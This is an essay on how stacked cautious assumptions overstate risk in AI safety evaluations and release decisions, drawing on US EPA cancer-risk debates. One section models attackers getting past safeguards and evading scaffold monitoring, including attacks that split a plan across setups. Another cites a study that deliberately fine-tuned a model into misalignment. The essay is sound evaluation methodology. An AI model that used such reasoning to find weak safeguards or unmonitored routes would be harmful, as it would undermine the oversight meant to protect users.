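Risk estimates often multiply several uncertain numbers. The expected damage from misuse might be the number of people who attempt an attack, times the chance that each gets past the safeguards, times the harm from each success. If an analyst uses a cautious value for every number, the product is far more cautious than any one of them.

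Suppose that the three factors are independent and *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves, and that all three curves have the same standard deviation σ. The 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645σ above the middle on the log scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so three 95th percentiles together come to 3 × 1.645σ above the middle. But the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only √3σ, because high values of one factor often meet low values of another. The cautious product is therefore

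3 × 1.645σ / (√3σ) = 1.645 × √3 = 2.85

standard deviations above the middle, which is about the 99.8th percentile. An analyst who wanted a 5% chance of underestimating the product has ended up with a chance of about 0.2%. To get the 95th percentile of the product, the analyst should use roughly the 83rd percentile of each factor, or simulate the product directly.

How much multiplying 95th percentiles overstates the true 95th percentile of the product depends on how uncertain the factors are. If each of three factors has a 95th percentile three times its median, the product of the 95th percentiles is 27 times the median product, while the true 95th percentile is only 6.7 times the median product.

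The same thing can happen inside one safety test. An evaluator might tell the judge to count doubtful answers as harmful, keep the worst of several answers, use the result from the worst prompt and then add a safety margin. Each precaution is defensible alone, but together they can fail a model that would pass under any one of them. US nuclear regulators moved away from stacking cautious assumptions partly for this reason. Evaluators can do the same by estimating each step as accurately as possible and adding caution once, at the end, so readers can see how much was added.

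### Highest hazard times weakest safeguard

A cautious summary may take the highest hazard capability from one setup and the weakest safeguard from another. The combination may describe an attacker who can't exist. Let h(e) be the model's success rate at a dangerous task in setup e once it agrees to help, and let g(e) be the chance that a request gets past the safeguards in that setup. An attacker who uses setup e succeeds with probability h(e) × g(e). In every setup, h(e) is at most the highest h and g(e) is at most the highest g, so

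max over e of [h(e) × g(e)] ≤ (max over e of h(e)) × (max over e of g(e)).

Unless the risk is zero, the two sides are equal only if a single setup has both the highest hazard and the weakest safeguard. In this invented example, a powerful scaffold makes the model more capable but also gives monitoring software more chances to detect an attack.

| Setup | Success if the model helps | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Overall chance of success |
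|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Powerful scaffold | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Worst of each | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The value in the last row is three times as high as anything an attacker can achieve with either setup. It also doesn't show how the possible fixes differ. Better monitoring of the scaffold can reduce only the 3%, while a better filter in the plain chat would reduce the 10%.

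The product of the two maxima is still useful for quick screening. If 30% is acceptable, the evaluator can pass the model without testing any combinations. If not, the evaluator should test whole attacks from start to finish, including attacks that switch between setups. For example, an attacker might get the forbidden part of a plan from the chat and use the scaffold for steps that look harmless. Such an attacker could succeed more than 10% of the time, so the highest product over single setups can understate the risk.

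### Minimax regret

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, a developer judges the release of a model by the highest credible probability of danger. If the other estimates are right, the developer may be giving up a safe and useful product, and maxmin doesn't count this loss. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is also cautious but counts both the harm from releasing a dangerous model and the loss from withholding a safe one.

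An option's *regret* is how much worse it is than the best option. As before, let M be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, F the loss from holding back a safe one, and p the probability of danger under one variant. If p is above F / (M + F), holding the model back is better, and releasing it has a regret of pM − (1 − p)F. If p is below that threshold, releasing the model is better, and holding it back has a regret of (1 − p)F − pM. The developer finds each option's highest regret across all the variants, then picks the option whose highest regret is lower.

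Comparing the two expressions gives a simple result. The developer should hold the model back when

(lowest p + highest p) / 2 > F / (M + F).

Maxmin compares the highest probability with the limit, whereas minimax regret compares the midpoint of the range.

With F = 1 and M = 99 again, the limit is 1%. Suppose the variants give estimates of 0.2%, 0.3% and 2%. The highest regret is 1.00 for release and 0.80 for holding back, so the developer should hold back under minimax regret, as under maxmin. If the highest estimate is 1.5% instead of 2%, the highest regret for release falls to 0.50, which is below the 0.80 for holding back. Minimax regret then permits release, while maxmin still forbids it.

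Noise also distorts the midpoint less. If the noise is symmetric, it lowers the lowest result as much as it raises the highest. In the earlier example with 1,000 variants, the highest result averages 19.7% and the lowest 0.3%, so their midpoint is the true rate of 10%.

Minimax regret has problems too. It depends on the two most extreme variants, so one faulty variant at either end can change the decision, and a developer can lower the midpoint by adding reassuring variants. In the example with a highest probability of 2%, adding a variant that suggests no danger would make the two options tie. If the credible probabilities run from 0 to 100%, the rule holds back every model for which M is greater than F, so it doesn't help an evaluator who knows nothing. The choice can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would pick, because each regret depends on the best option available.

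### Two comparisons of the maximum with the mean

A worst-case score can separate models well when they differ a lot. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) deliberately damaged Gemma 3 4B, a small model that reads images and text, by training it on 1,500 examples of racially stereotyped remarks about photographs of faces. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and varied the number of those parameters by changing a setting called the rank. They asked each version questions about unrelated pictures, collected three answers per question, and kept the answer that a judge rated most misaligned on a scale from 0 to 100.

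The average of these worst scores was 1.4 for the original model, 39.1 for the version trained at rank 8 and 70.7 at rank 128. Using the mean of the three answers' scores instead lowered the rank 128 result to 55.2, but misalignment still rose with rank. The original model's 1.4 shows that a worst-of-three rule doesn't have to fail every model, even with a judge instructed to choose the higher score when unsure and to treat ambiguous answers as harmful.

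This is a mild test of the worst-case view. The three answers came from the same setup, so the highest of them can't reflect differences between prompts or scaffolds, and a maximum over three draws is inflated much less than one over a thousand. Gaps of 30 points or more would show up in almost any summary. Even here, with a threshold of 60, the rank-128 model would fail if judged by its worst answers but pass if judged by its average ones.

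Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared the maximum score over several prompts with the mean in 672 pairs of otherwise identical test setups. They wanted scores clearly distinguishable from guessing, so they measured the gap between the best model's final score and chance. The maximum gave a larger gap in 94% of the pairs. The median increase was 22%, with only 7% more noise. The maximum also gave a higher ratio of gap to noise in 80% of the pairs.

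Qian and colleagues point out that part of the maximum's apparent advantage is automatic. Even when a model is only guessing, its highest score over several prompts exceeds its mean score, but the comparison used the chance level for a single prompt. By the end of training, the highest accuracy was on average 5.3 points above the mean, but it was already 3.0 points above at the earliest stage they tested. The mean rose more steadily during training in 58% of the pairs and ranked the models slightly more consistently. For a developer choosing between models, consistent ranking is more useful than a large gap above chance.

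The models behind the 672 pairs also differ greatly from those in a release decision. Qian and colleagues used 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text, to find good ways of comparing training data early in development. These are *base models*, which can continue a text but haven't learned to follow instructions. Such a model may fail simply because the prompt doesn't make the task clear, and taking the maximum then keeps the score from the prompt that worked. A leading chatbot understands almost any phrasing, and in a refusal test a different prompt mainly changes whether the model is willing to answer. The tasks were also ordinary language tests, where a high score is good.

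### The dispute over cancer risk estimates

US regulators faced many of these questions when they estimated how many cancers a chemical would cause. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, two policy scholars at Harvard, attacked this practice in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), which describes caution at every step. The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It calculated the highest individual risk for a person who spent their whole life at the most polluted spot. It also used the results from the most sensitive animals tested and counted benign tumors along with malignant ones.

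If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst doubles the expected value of each, the estimate is 32 times too high. Experts assessing a dry-cleaning fluid considered just two options for each of three factors, and their estimates differed by up to a factor of 35,000. Under its usual procedure, the EPA would have chosen the cautious option for each factor and ended up near the top of that range.

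Nichols and Zeckhauser's more serious criticism is that uneven caution ranks risks in the wrong order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B in favor of A makes people less safe. Basing risk estimates on the most sensitive species causes this problem, because the estimates tend to rise with the number of species tested. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, in *Resources*, similarly argues that comparing worst cases distorts priorities because some are much less plausible than others.

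Even a correct upper bound can lead to the wrong choice. In another of their examples, one chemical gives 1 person in 10,000 cancer each year. A second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of giving 1 person in 1,000 cancer. A regulator who compares upper bounds picks the first, although a person's overall risk from the second is only 1 in 20,000. An AI company faces a similar choice if holding back a new model means customers keep using an old one. If the company compares the new model's worst-case figure with the old model's average, it may leave the more dangerous model in service.

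Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the expected value, weighting each estimate by the probability that it is right. If scientists give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. They admitted that nobody could judge such probabilities objectively at several important steps, so regulators would have to ask experts for subjective ones. Their criticism of cautious estimates applies best to an evaluator's uncertainty about judges and scoring. It applies less well to attacks, because an attacker looks for the weakest setup, while pollution doesn't seek out the most sensitive person.

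The committee behind a 1994 US National Research Council report on risk assessment could not agree on this question, so the report printed both sides. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, proposed that when scientists can't tell which of several models is right, the EPA should discard the implausible ones and use whichever remaining model gives the highest risk. Under this proposal, the agency would replace that default only when scientists generally agree that another model now represents the cautious end of the plausible range.

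Finkel argued that the public would rather overspend on safety than suffer avoidable deaths, just as a traveler would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late. Choosing a median or a mean also involves a value judgment about errors, so neither is a neutral scientific alternative. If an agency always uses the 95th percentile, its estimate moves closer to the median as uncertainty shrinks, so caution should cost less as knowledge improves.

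On compounding, Finkel also replied that a few extreme values can pull the mean of a very uncertain quantity far above its median. If a lognormal quantity is uncertain by a factor of 25 in either direction, its mean is almost as high as its 95th percentile. Multiplying several such 95th percentiles therefore hardly overstates the expected product, and would understate it if the uncertainty were even wider.

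Finkel's math is right, but it applies only when uncertainty is enormous. If three quantities are each uncertain by a factor of only 2, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives about 15 times the expected product. A harmful-response rate can't exceed 100%, so one with a median estimate of 10% has little room for the extreme values Finkel's argument requires. His reply could apply to the number of people who will attempt an attack, but Nichols and Zeckhauser's warning fits most test scores better.

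Roger McClellan and Warner North wrote the opposing statement, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious assumptions as a starting point when specific data are missing, but objected to making caution the test for replacing those assumptions, because this would keep risk estimates high and discourage research. They gave the example of formaldehyde, for which the upper bound on the cancer risk from breathing one part per million fell from 1.6% to 0.28% and then to 0.033% as scientists measured how much of the chemical reached the tissues of rats and then monkeys.

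An evaluator who corrects a harsh judge with human labels makes a similar improvement. Under Finkel's standard, the evaluator would need general agreement among experts before using the lower figure. That protects the public from developers who pick convenient corrections, but it could keep a poor judge in use for years.

McClellan and North also thought that reporting a single cautious number gives too much power to whoever chooses the assumptions. They preferred to give decision-makers the range of possibilities with their probabilities. They would tell their airport traveler that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, and that the chance of needing more than an hour is under 5%.

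Finkel answered that he had never asked for a single number. He wanted the EPA to choose a cautious model and then publish the full uncertainty within it. He also found it inconsistent to accept caution when choosing an assumption but not when replacing it. He argued that if decision-makers are supposed to add their own safety margin to a middle estimate, they need to know what the cautious models predict to decide how large the margin should be.

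Finkel conceded part of Nichols and Zeckhauser's case on comparisons. He suggested keeping the level of caution roughly constant across chemicals and also using middle estimates when ranking risks. He noted that no single ranking is correct when medians and upper bounds produce different orders. For AI models, his approach would mean ranking them by a middle result under the same variants and using a cautious figure to decide whether each passes. The committee recommended no principle for choosing or replacing default assumptions.
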